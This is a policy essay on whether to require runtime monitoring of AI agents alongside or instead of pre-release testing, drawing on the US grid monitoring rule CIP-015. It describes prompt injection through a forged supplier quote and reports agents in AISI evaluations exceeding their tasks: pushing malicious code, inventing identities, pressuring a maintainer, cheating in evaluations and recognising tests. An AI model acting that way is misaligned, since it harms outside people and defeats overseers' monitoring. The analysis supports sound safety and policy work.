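# Requiring organizations to monitor AI agents in use, compared with testing before release

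## AI agents, testing before release and monitoring in use

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools to do things like run code, send messages or change files. Businesses use agents to write software, buy supplies and handle correspondence, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States are working out what to require of the companies that build agents and the organizations that run them. One possible safeguard is testing before release, which means evaluating a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before customers can use it. Another is runtime monitoring, which means recording and reviewing what an agent does while it works, to notice and stop misbehaviour. US electricity regulators have approved a rule that will require grid operators to monitor traffic inside their own networks, starting with control centres in 2028. A similar rule for AI would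 require organizations to monitor what agents do inside their networks. It is still undecided whether the law should require this, and whether testing before release would still be necessary if it did.

Descriptions of AI agents differ in emphasis. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of how the EU's AI Act applies to agents, stresses that agents act independently to pursue complex goals, with limited human oversight. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, starts from the AI model at the centre of an agent, such as a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text). *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a summary of the guide by the law firm Reed Smith, lists the remaining parts: inputs, tools, permissions,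 outside data sources, memory and outputs. The list of parts is more useful for writing rules, because tools and permissions determine what an agent can damage.

### A purchasing agent at work

Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent that reorders spare parts. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer. The manufacturer, which runs the agent in its own work, is the operator. The nearest terms in the EU AI Act are "provider", for whoever puts a system on the market, and "deployer", for whoever uses one under its own authority. A software firm may also sell the manufacturer a finished purchasing agent that relies on the developer's model.

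The model only produces text. A program around it sends it the task and a list of tools. When the model's text contains a request for a tool (a "tool call"), the program runs that tool with the agent's login, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

A purchasing officer tells an AI agent to reorder air filters for the Leeds plant on a budget of £3,000. The agent first searches the officer's mailbox. Unless someone has restricted its access, it can read everything the officer can read. It finds a message from the plant manager, who wants 60 filters by Friday, and another with a supplier's quote. The record of the run now contains the instruction, the search, the text of both messages and the time of each event.

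The agent next queries the stock database and gets back a few rows showing 12 filters left, two approved suppliers, and prices of £38 and £41. The exact query and the rows go into the record. The database server may also log the query. The request crosses the company's internal network, so someone watching network traffic could see that the agent's machine had contacted the database, but not why.

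Before ordering, the model may write out a comparison of price and delivery date. A model's chain of thought is the text, like this comparison, in which it reasons before acting. The operator can keep this text only if the developer passes it on.

Then the agent orders 60 filters at £38 each, £2,280 in all, through the supplier's website. Until now it has only read information, but this order commits the company's money to an outside supplier. The record now includes the tool call, with the quantity, price and delivery address, and the supplier's confirmation number. Finally, the agent updates the database and emails the plant manager.

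A trace is the ordered record of one agent run, including its instructions, tool calls, results and outputs. A complete trace may not exist, because the program around the model records only what its builders set it to record, while the mail server, the database and the supplier each hold part of the record.

A fraudster could email a quote containing a line that tells a company's AI agent to register a new supplier, order from it and attach the current price list. Security specialists call this prompt injection. An agent that follows the line uses only permissions it already has, because searching mail, editing the supplier table and placing orders are all part of its job. To detect the fraud, someone would have to read the email, the database change and the order together.

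Agents have done comparable work in real offices, with mixed results. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found and sourced products that employees wanted, but the machine had lost money by the end of the month because Claude kept selling metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who prompted it. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but they built up over many transactions and depended heavily on where the agent was working and who was talking to it.

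### What testers and monitors see, and what they can stop

Testers choose their own tasks. For the purchasing agent, they could build an imitation mailbox, plant a few hundred forged quotes in it and count how often the model follows them. If the count is too high, the developer can delay the release or train the model further, which benefits every future customer. But the testers cannot know that a particular manufacturer will let its agent register new suppliers without anyone's approval. Gardhouse and colleagues make the general point that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model is used with particular tools in a particular environment.

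Runtime monitoring examines what the agent does with the manufacturer's actual mail and orders. People can review the agent's traces themselves, but the traces are long, so much of the reading is done by a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reads traces and raises alarms. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, describe the common arrangement in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). A language model reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both, alongside ordinary network monitoring. An alarm matters only if it leads to a response, which in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) can be an automated safeguard, such as halting the run, or review by a human.

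| | Testing before release | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before customers can use the model | While an agent works |
| Who does it | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Usually the operator; the developer for agents it runs itself |
| What they observe | Behaviour on tasks that testers choose | Actions on real mail, databases and accounts |
| What they can stop | The release, for all customers at once | A single action, a run or a login at one organization |

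The last row is important for policy. A failed test can protect customers who have never heard of it, but a monitor at the manufacturer helps other companies only if somebody passes the warning on.

### Logging, guardrails, approval and incident reports

Several other controls resemble monitoring closely enough that a loosely worded rule could confuse them with it. The forged quote helps to separate them.

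Logging means recording what an agent does without reviewing it. Monitoring needs a log, but a company can keep excellent logs for years without noticing a problem. The manufacturer's log, for example, would contain the whole fraud, but the auditor might not read it until March.

A guardrail is a fixed block. The manufacturer might cap orders at £3,000 and refuse any supplier missing from the approved list. Such blocks act instantly and need no judgement, but they would not stop the forged order, because it is under the cap and the agent has just added the fraudster to the list. Monitors can block actions too, as Taylor and colleagues describe, but they do so based on an assessment of what the agent has done so far in the run, whereas a guardrail applies a condition that someone wrote in advance.

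With human approval, the agent pauses before a given action until a person agrees. The purchasing officer sees a request to approve an order of 60 filters for £2,280. The quantity and price are right, so she clicks yes. Unlike most controls, approval comes before the harm, but the officer judges a single action without seeing the email that led to it. She also has to be at her desk to respond, and an operator who wanted a person to approve every step would have little reason to buy an agent.

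When the manufacturer reports an incident such as a fraud to the police, the software firm or a regulator, others can learn from it. But the manufacturer can only report what it has noticed, so incident reporting depends on monitoring or on chance discovery.

Official usage is looser than these distinctions. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report by the US standards agency based on three workshops and a literature review, uses "post-deployment monitoring" as a broad term that includes field studies and incident tracking. NIST regards monitoring in this broad sense as crucial for confident, widespread adoption. That may well be right, but if a rule requires only "post-deployment monitoring", a company could comply by studying twice a year how its staff use the agent, without anyone reading a single trace.

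### When an agent counts as deployed

Two things disrupt the sequence that the word "deployed" suggests, in which the developer trains a model, tests it and releases it, and customers then run agents.

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before or without public release. It can begin months before any customer gets access. The developer is then also the operator, and its agents may be working on the company's own code and research while release tests are still under way. A monitoring duty that began at release would start too late to cover this work. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, often made from the developers' own internal models, are now the main oversight of agents in internal use. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and check, among other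 things, whether monitors cover every internal use and would detect an agent running without authorization. They have some stake in the argument, since they are piloting such evaluations with OpenAI, but their concern is consistent with AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which places some of the newer risks in the development stage.

Testing agents safely before release can also require monitoring them as they run, because some tests use real networks. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used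 it against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened internet access, reconsidered how it designs evaluations and began monitoring them in real time.

AISI's practice is not unusual. METR, a research organization that evaluates what advanced models can do, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI monitors during training and evaluation as well as after deployment. Access to real systems is therefore a better trigger for a monitoring duty than the date of release. The duty would apply whenever an agent can act on those systems, whether the model is on sale, in internal use or under test.

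### Two versions of the policy question

People who favour a monitoring rule can mean either of two things, and the evidence they need differs.

If monitoring is required in addition to testing, developers still evaluate the model before release, and operators also watch the agents they run. Supporters of this version have to show that monitoring catches enough of what tests miss to justify the reviewers' time, the storage, and the private mail that ends up in traces. The EU has already partly adopted this approach for developers. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under its voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, a developer assesses risk partly through model evaluations and partly through monitoring after release.

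Replacing testing with monitoring would excuse organizations that monitor their agents from some or all tests. This is attractive because tests take time and their results become outdated. Gardhouse and colleagues make a related criticism of the EU AI Act, which relies largely on reports that companies make before a system reaches the market. A report can be accurate when filed and still miss what the agent later does. They suggest putting less weight on one-off reports and more on ongoing visibility into agents' behaviour, but they do not propose dropping tests.

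Replacing testing with monitoring needs much stronger proof, because monitoring would have to catch, in time, whatever the tests would have kept off the market. This may be feasible for an agent that orders air filters, since someone can often cancel an order the same afternoon. It is far less plausible for an agent that could send a customer database to a stranger in seconds. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites as evidence AISI's own incident and one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

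Some of the best evidence on whether monitors work comes from testing before release, so a law that replaced these tests with monitoring would remove one of the main ways to check whether the monitoring works. Taylor and colleagues used AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent. They found that many of those properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. An operator who studied only its own traces would struggle to discover this, because a run that gets past the monitor looks like a harmless run.

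### The order of decisions

Whoever drafts a monitoring rule has to make a series of choices. The order matters, because each choice narrows the ones after it.

1. How far to rely on tests. Whatever tests cannot show is what monitoring has to cover.
2. Whom to bind. The purchasing agent's mail and database records sit with the manufacturer, while the developer may hold the chain of thought.
3. What to record, and in how much detail. A reviewer has to be able to connect the forged quote with the order that followed it.
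4. How to detect misbehaviour in the records, and how quickly someone must act on an alarm.
5. How to protect the records, which by this stage contain employees' mail and suppliers' prices and would be worth stealing.
6. How to enforce the duty, given that an organization can leave a monitor switched on and ignore it.
7. How to tell whether the rule works. This comes last in logic, but the drafter has to plan for it before the rule takes effect, since it is very hard to reconstruct afterwards how often agents misbehaved before anyone was watching.

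## What testing before release can and cannot show

The EU, California, New York and the US federal government have already partly decided how far to rely on tests. Each has arrangements for evaluating the most capable AI models, and these differ most in what happens after a bad result.

| Regime | Who tests | What they test for | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | The developer must reduce the risk or hold the model back, judged by criteria it sets itself |
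| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | Catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons | The developer publishes a summary and takes whatever steps its own framework promises |
| US federal arrangement | Government agencies, in addition to the developer | Advanced cyber abilities, measured against a classified benchmark | No published consequence, though officials have asked for a limited release and used export controls |

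### The European code and the two state laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the code decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, tests each model against that standard and reports to the EU's AI Office when it releases the model. It also agrees that if the risk is too high, it will not go ahead until it has reduced it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

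Each developer writes the standard it has to meet, which is a weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that so much discretion, along with industry's role in setting technical standards, could weaken the constraints on agents. The Act also requires an assessment before sale for systems it classes as high-risk, but they point out that agents do not necessarily count as high-risk. An agent that reorders spare parts probably would not. Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

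California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths in one incident. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and both laws also require reports of serious incidents.

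Neither law orders a developer to withhold a model that does badly in tests. But a developer that breaks its own published framework violates SB 53, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework to withhold a model that gets a certain test result, the state can enforce that promise, which also gives companies a reason to make few such promises.

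### The US federal arrangement

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, focuses on the cyber abilities of AI models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark for these abilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", according to another firm, Pillsbury. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".

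The length of this window was disputed. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The public may wait longer than 30 days, because general release usually comes after the partners get access, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

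Participation is formally voluntary, and the order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the model was unavailable to all users until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after officials approved the launch in July.

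*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing. That is a lot to conclude from two cases, but they do show that officials can delay or reverse a release without citing a public standard. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and has not published it. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in Transformer, called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" but accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases. The test questions should stay secret because a benchmark of cyberattacks could help attackers, but it is much harder to see why the consequences of failing should be secret.

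### A dangerous ability found before release

The best recent evidence for testing comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted by its designers for models to find, and outside security experts helped design and review it.

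*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network whose defences included single sign-on, protected internal traffic and security software on each machine. The models began on a computer with network access but no login for the company's systems. The testers gave them only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division.

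Three OpenAI models took the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time. In April, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular, an outside evaluator, also measured a large jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its "hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither solved any in the top tier.

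The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, which had no cloud systems or real users, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. The result therefore does not show whether a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network, or whether the models could avoid detection.

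Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Testing without safeguards also makes sense before a release, because it shows what someone could do with a stolen copy or by talking the model out of its refusals.

Results like these led OpenAI to announce, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, that it could not rule out the model reaching the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, among other things, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The classification requires extra safeguards before release, SecurityWeek reports. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse more often. In the company's tests, it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to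 refuse about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of high-risk users.

Requiring operators to monitor their own agents would have done little here, because someone who rents a model to attack a company is the operator and will not report himself.

### Why a clean result proves less

If a model breaks into a test network, testers know it has that ability, provided they check how it got in. They need to check because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Finding nothing wrong is weaker evidence, partly because customers may run an agent far more often than testers do. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one run out of 10,000, a tester who runs it 500 times has about a 5% chance of seeing this even once, while customers who run it a million times can expect it about a hundred times.

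Whether a test reveals bad behavior also depends on which tasks the testers choose. In the exercise where agents acted against real people, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. The reviewers found 19 actions outside the assigned task, in 10 of the runs, and traced them to a single challenge, according to DataCentreNews UK. Without that challenge, the models would have appeared well behaved. In one run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, invented online identities to win approval for it and put pressure on a maintainer, who rejected the code.

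Two testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was far less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to get around safety restrictions, but in AISI's simulations, Astra attempted unauthorized attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings may well be correct, since the scenarios differed.

The usual response is to test more scenarios and make them more realistic, which helps up to a point. Within weeks of disclosing the incident, AISI had simulated the same general kind of attack and tested a newer model on it. But realism adds risk, because the internet access that made AISI's tests realistic also let its agents reach real people.

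### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well in the test and differently in use, much as some diesel cars passed laboratory tests but polluted on the road. In April 2026 AISI published an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside an isolated computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

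This shows that an agent can work out where it is, even when testers have tried to prevent it. It does not show how often models do so during ordinary tests, or whether they then change their behaviour. Whether they change their behaviour matters more for a rule, but it is harder to establish, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave just as well outside it.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, some results are weakened more than others. The Astra models may have known that Zero Energy was a simulation, but they still had to break into it. Recognition is a problem for tests that a model passes by holding back, such as a test of whether it will follow a forged instruction or whether it has a dangerous skill. Testers can remove the clues they know about and compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use. That comparison requires traces from real work, so anyone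 who wants to trust the tests also has a reason to want monitoring.

### New tools, data and instructions

After a developer has finished testing, operators add their own tools, permissions and instructions. Even the wording of an instruction can greatly change how often a model misbehaves. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports an AISI simulation in which the model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs with one instruction and in 2 of 500 with a changed one. A developer that tested only the changed instruction would have reported a rate of 0.4% and missed the 12% rate that an operator using the first would have faced.

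Someone with direct access to a model can also train it further. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites research in which training a model on a few harmful examples, for perhaps $200, removed its safeguards. Testing the original model would not show what the altered one will do.

The operator could also test the agent, after connecting its own tools and before letting the agent act. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give an example from a Vietnamese bank. They ran an agent that screens customers for money laundering, but in "shadow mode", so its decisions did not take effect. It processed 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, because one setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The model's developer could hardly have found this fault, because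 it was in the bank's own configuration.

Tuan and Sanyal propose generating tests automatically from a formal description of an industry's rules, then issuing a certificate for the exact version of the agent that passes. Their pilot produced 1,800 scenarios across finance, insurance and healthcare. Their method covered 48.3% of the legal requirements they checked, against 33.1% for a common method that builds scenarios around imagined users, but it still left more than half of the requirements untested. Its advantage over asking a language model for scenarios was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. A certificate would be useful evidence that an operator had looked for faults, but only weak evidence that the agent had none. Because it would apply only to the version tested, it would in effect lapse whenever the operator changed a tool or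 a permission.

### Long runs, many agents and short deadlines

An agent can go wrong slowly, as its memory fills up or the data around it changes. Researchers have paid little attention to this. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on checking agents by each paper's main concern. They counted 105 on behaviour in general and only 14 on whether a system stays reliable over time. These counts cover published papers, not what developers test privately. A regulator who wanted to require a test of an agent's reliability over six months would still find few established methods to cite.

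Mirto and colleagues also explain that testing the parts separately is not enough, because failures often arise from how an agent's planning, memory and tools interact with each other and with other agents. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent. Each company may have tested its own agent thoroughly without anyone having tested the two together.

The problem of long runs is the easier one to fix, because the main obstacle is money. Standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears. The Zero Energy runs show that tests lasting a day or two are practical, and their typical cost of $168 is small for a leading developer. Combinations of agents are much harder to test, because there are too many to try and most do not exist until customers create them.

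Testing before release is also limited by time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days before the launch, 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November, and AISI's findings appeared on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. Four days were enough to show that the model could break in, but would not have been enough to study a failure that takes weeks to develop, or to redesign a test that turned out to be flawed. At GPT-6 Astra's median speed, a single run would have taken nearly half of that time.

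Tests also go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for a long time, but models solved it on first use.

A regulator can respond by requiring longer access for testers, or by requiring developers to repeat tests after release and whenever they change the model substantially. Repeating tests is probably better, since it can also cover new attack methods and tools. It works best for models that customers use through the developer's own servers, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw them. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can only warn them about a bad result.

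### The case for acting before there is anything to test

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that testing before release comes too late, because a dangerous model already exists by the time its developer tests it. Someone could steal the model, or the developer could release it by accident. Commercial pressure may also lead a developer to rush a finished model through its tests. The think tank therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

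The paper's examples come from the early years of chatbots, but its central point is more pressing now that companies use models internally before release. A model that does badly in a release test may already have had access to the company's systems.

It is hard to know which projects to stop, because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. AISI revised its forecasts of cyber ability upwards several times in 2026. Such surprises are arguably a reason for caution, but they also mean that a regulator deciding in advance would often have to guess, and could block harmless projects while allowing dangerous ones. A ban on a defined purpose, such as building a model to design weapons, would require less guesswork, but it would not have covered the Astra models, which are general-purpose systems.

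Testing during development is a more practical compromise. The EU code already calls for lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life cycle, including before it is finished. A developer could then tighten security or restrict internal use as soon as a dangerous ability appeared.

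## The electricity grid's internal monitoring rule as a model

CIP-015-1, the US rule on monitoring traffic inside grid operators' networks, is an example of a legal duty to monitor. Nobody has to comply until October 2028, so there is no evidence yet on whether the rule stops attacks. But lawmakers can already study its wording, the objections to it and how long it took to write.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, can order a new reliability standard. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a standards body that FERC has certified, drafts the standard. Power companies and others with a stake in the grid vote on the draft before it goes to FERC, which can then approve and enforce it.

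### Why guarding the border was not enough

Earlier grid rules focused on the "electronic security perimeter", the logical border around a network of control systems. Control centres had to check traffic crossing that border for malicious communications, and operators had to look for malicious code on individual devices. The rules did not require anyone to monitor traffic between machines inside the border.

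FERC described the resulting gap in its Order 887, *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2023). The rules treated vendors and people with authorized access as trustworthy, although either could introduce a threat. An employee with administrator rights could collect data, create accounts and delete logs without anyone noticing. A trusted vendor could unknowingly let attackers in, as happened when attackers got into SolarWinds' production systems and added malicious code to its legitimate software updates, which gave them access to customers' networks. FERC also pointed to attacks on Ukraine's grid, arguing that an intruder inside the perimeter could do whatever an authorized user could, including operate the power system.

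Internal monitoring can reveal such an intruder because anyone who moves from machine to machine has to use the network. FERC divides the work into collection, detection and analysis. Suppose a maintenance computer in a control centre normally contacts one server, and one night it tries to log in to 40. Sensors record the connections. Detection software compares them with a baseline of normal traffic and raises an alarm. An engineer then analyses the record to determine whether the cause is an intruder or an unannounced software update. If it is an intruder, the record also helps to date the break-in, so the operator knows which backups are safe to restore.

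### The three requirements

The text of NERC's *CIP-015-1* is nine pages long, and the duties themselves take up less than two.

Requirement R1 says an operator must use a "risk-based rationale" to choose which data to collect from its network. The operator must also have at least one method of detecting anomalous activity in that data, and at least one method of evaluating what it detects to decide what to do next.

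R2 requires the operator to retain data about activity it has judged anomalous, at least until it has dealt with that activity. R3 requires the operator to protect the data from unauthorized deletion or modification, because an intruder may try to erase the evidence.

The operator decides almost everything else. NERC sets no limit on how long detection may take, how many attacks a method may miss or how many false alarms it may raise. In Order 887, FERC told NERC to address the need for a baseline, but the final text lists a baseline as one of four examples of evidence an operator can offer to show it has a detection method. R1 requires a way of deciding on further action, which might include using the incident response plan that another grid standard covers, but it does not require anyone to stop an attack.

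Some of this freedom is justified. Power companies' networks differ, and Electricity Canada, an industry association, told FERC that companies may be able to analyse traffic without a baseline. FERC agreed that the standard should be technology-neutral. A more precise rule might also have tied operators to the detection methods of 2023.

R2 is harder to defend because it reduces storage costs but makes slow attacks harder to investigate. It requires the operator to keep data only on activity already judged anomalous, and NERC adds in a note that the operator need not keep the rest. If the detection method misses an intrusion, the operator may delete traffic that could have revealed it later. FERC's Order 907, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), cites a warning from NIST that an intruder can stay undetected "for days or even months". An operator that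 learns of an intrusion in June, from some other clue, may have no record of how it began in March.

### Almost ten years from proposal to full effect

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2022 | FERC proposes an internal monitoring standard |
| 19 January 2023 | FERC issues Order 887, which gives NERC 15 months to submit one |
| 24 June 2024 | NERC submits CIP-015-1 |
| 19 September 2024 | FERC proposes to approve the standard and to widen it |
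| 26 June 2025 | FERC issues Order 907, approving CIP-015-1 and ordering a wider version |
| 10 August 2026 | FERC approves the wider version, CIP-015-2 |
| 1 October 2028 | Control centres must comply with CIP-015-1 |
| 1 October 2029 | CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1, and control centres must also monitor their access-control systems |
| 1 October 2030 | Substations, power plants and other sites covered by the rule must comply |
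| 1 October 2031 | Those sites must also monitor their access-control systems |

Much of the wait is due to equipment. NERC writes in its *Implementation Plan* that operators may need to buy sensors from a fairly small number of vendors, alter their networks and learn to process large amounts of data. They may also have to shut down working facilities to install the equipment. Control centres must comply first because a compromise there poses the greatest risk to reliability.

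Disagreement between NERC and FERC also added time. NERC's 2024 text covered only networks inside the perimeter, but FERC had meant its order to include monitoring of certain systems outside the perimeter that control or record electronic or physical access. These include login servers, remote-access connections and the servers behind badge readers. An attacker who takes over one of them can enter the protected network looking like a trusted user. FERC approved NERC's text as an improvement but ordered a wider version within 12 months of the new order taking effect.

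CIP-015-2 is that wider version. It won 87% approval in the industry ballot, and NERC filed it on 1 July 2026, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. Nobody protested, so FERC approved it in a two-page letter. The letter changed none of the compliance dates, as the consultancy Ampyx Cyber explains in *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026). The drafters went beyond what FERC had ordered by adding shared computing infrastructure, such as a machine that hosts several virtual servers, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026).

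Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, told FERC in response to the 2022 proposal that it already voluntarily monitored most of its more important systems in this way. But Dragos reports that only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed had adequate network monitoring. Dragos sells monitoring products, and its clients may not be typical, so the true share could be quite different. Still, the figure suggests that voluntary adoption has left large gaps.

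### Objections over scope, false alarms and cost

Commenters disagreed about how much of the grid to include, but hardly any opposed internal monitoring altogether. NERC's standards classify control systems as high, medium or low impact, based on the harm their loss or misuse could do. FERC first proposed to cover all high- and medium-impact systems.

Power companies objected that many medium-impact systems have no two-way network connection to the outside. That makes them harder to attack, but also harder to monitor from a central location. Idaho Power warned that companies might add connections to comply, giving attackers a new way in. FERC was persuaded and left the unconnected medium-impact systems out of the rule.

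FERC also exempted low-impact systems, although it agreed that the risks within them were similar. There are far more low-impact systems, and operators do not have to list them individually, so a duty to monitor them would have been difficult to define or audit. FERC asked NERC to study both exempted groups and said it might eventually need to include at least some low-impact systems.

FERC was less receptive to ITC, a transmission company, which argued that internal monitoring was poor value for its small, simple networks and that allowing only approved programs to run would give comparable security. FERC replied that such a control works on individual devices and does not monitor traffic, so it and internal monitoring are separate layers of defence.

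The dispute resumed when FERC proposed to extend the rule to access-control systems outside the perimeter. Five trade associations said this would strain budgets, supply chains and staff. They added that companies might need different tools inside and outside the perimeter, which would produce more false alarms and "alert fatigue", where staff get so many warnings that they stop taking them seriously. The associations asked FERC to order a study first, or at least to limit the extension to the riskiest systems.

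FERC had a good answer on scope to the associations, which regarded systems that only monitor access as less dangerous than those that control it. An attacker who takes over a monitoring system can learn how the network controls access and use that knowledge to get in. FERC also thought a study unnecessary, because attackers were already targeting these systems. Two of three incidents involving the bulk power system in NERC's 2024 report were attempts to compromise access-control systems outside the perimeter. That is a tiny sample, but FERC also cited a Chinese state-sponsored group that had extracted an entire database from an identity-management system.

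FERC's answer on false alarms is weaker. It reminded operators that they choose their own tools, and suggested setting thresholds and baselines so that only traffic with signs of malicious intent triggers an alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more attacks, and FERC gave no figures for either effect. In comments that NERC (2025) collected while drafting the wider standard, one commenter warned that access-control systems may share a network with many unrelated devices, whose traffic would distract staff from real security events.

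FERC said the associations had provided "no evidence" that the extension would be inefficient. It also said the extension's benefits would exceed its costs, but it did not quantify either. The only costs it estimated for CIP-015-1 were for paperwork.

FERC expects about 400 of the 1,636 US entities subject to the grid's cybersecurity standards to have extra paperwork. Each would spend 340 hours a year, for three years, documenting things such as its choice of data, its detection methods and how it protects its records. FERC values the time at about $85 an hour, the average for a lawyer, an electrical engineer and an office worker. The total is 136,000 hours and $11.6 million a year.

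That works out to about $29,000 per entity. The table in the order gives $32,116, but this is probably a mistake, because the individual items in the table also add up to about $29,000. The estimate leaves out sensors, software, storage and the engineers who investigate alarms, so quoting it as the price of a monitoring mandate would understate the cost, perhaps greatly.

### What carries over to AI agents

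The reasoning about trusted insiders fits AI agents well. An organization gives an agent a login and lets it work inside the network, as it would a new employee or a vendor's software. Good results in testing before release may justify letting the agent in, as a border check would, but someone still needs to monitor what it does there.

FERC's auditors found more AI tools operating inside the grid's protected networks in 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026). Operators generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access.

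The rule is a precedent for monitoring agents in addition to testing them, but not for replacing testing with monitoring. FERC required operators to keep their border checks when they added monitoring inside their networks. It presented internal monitoring as an extra layer, useful whether or not the other controls had failed.

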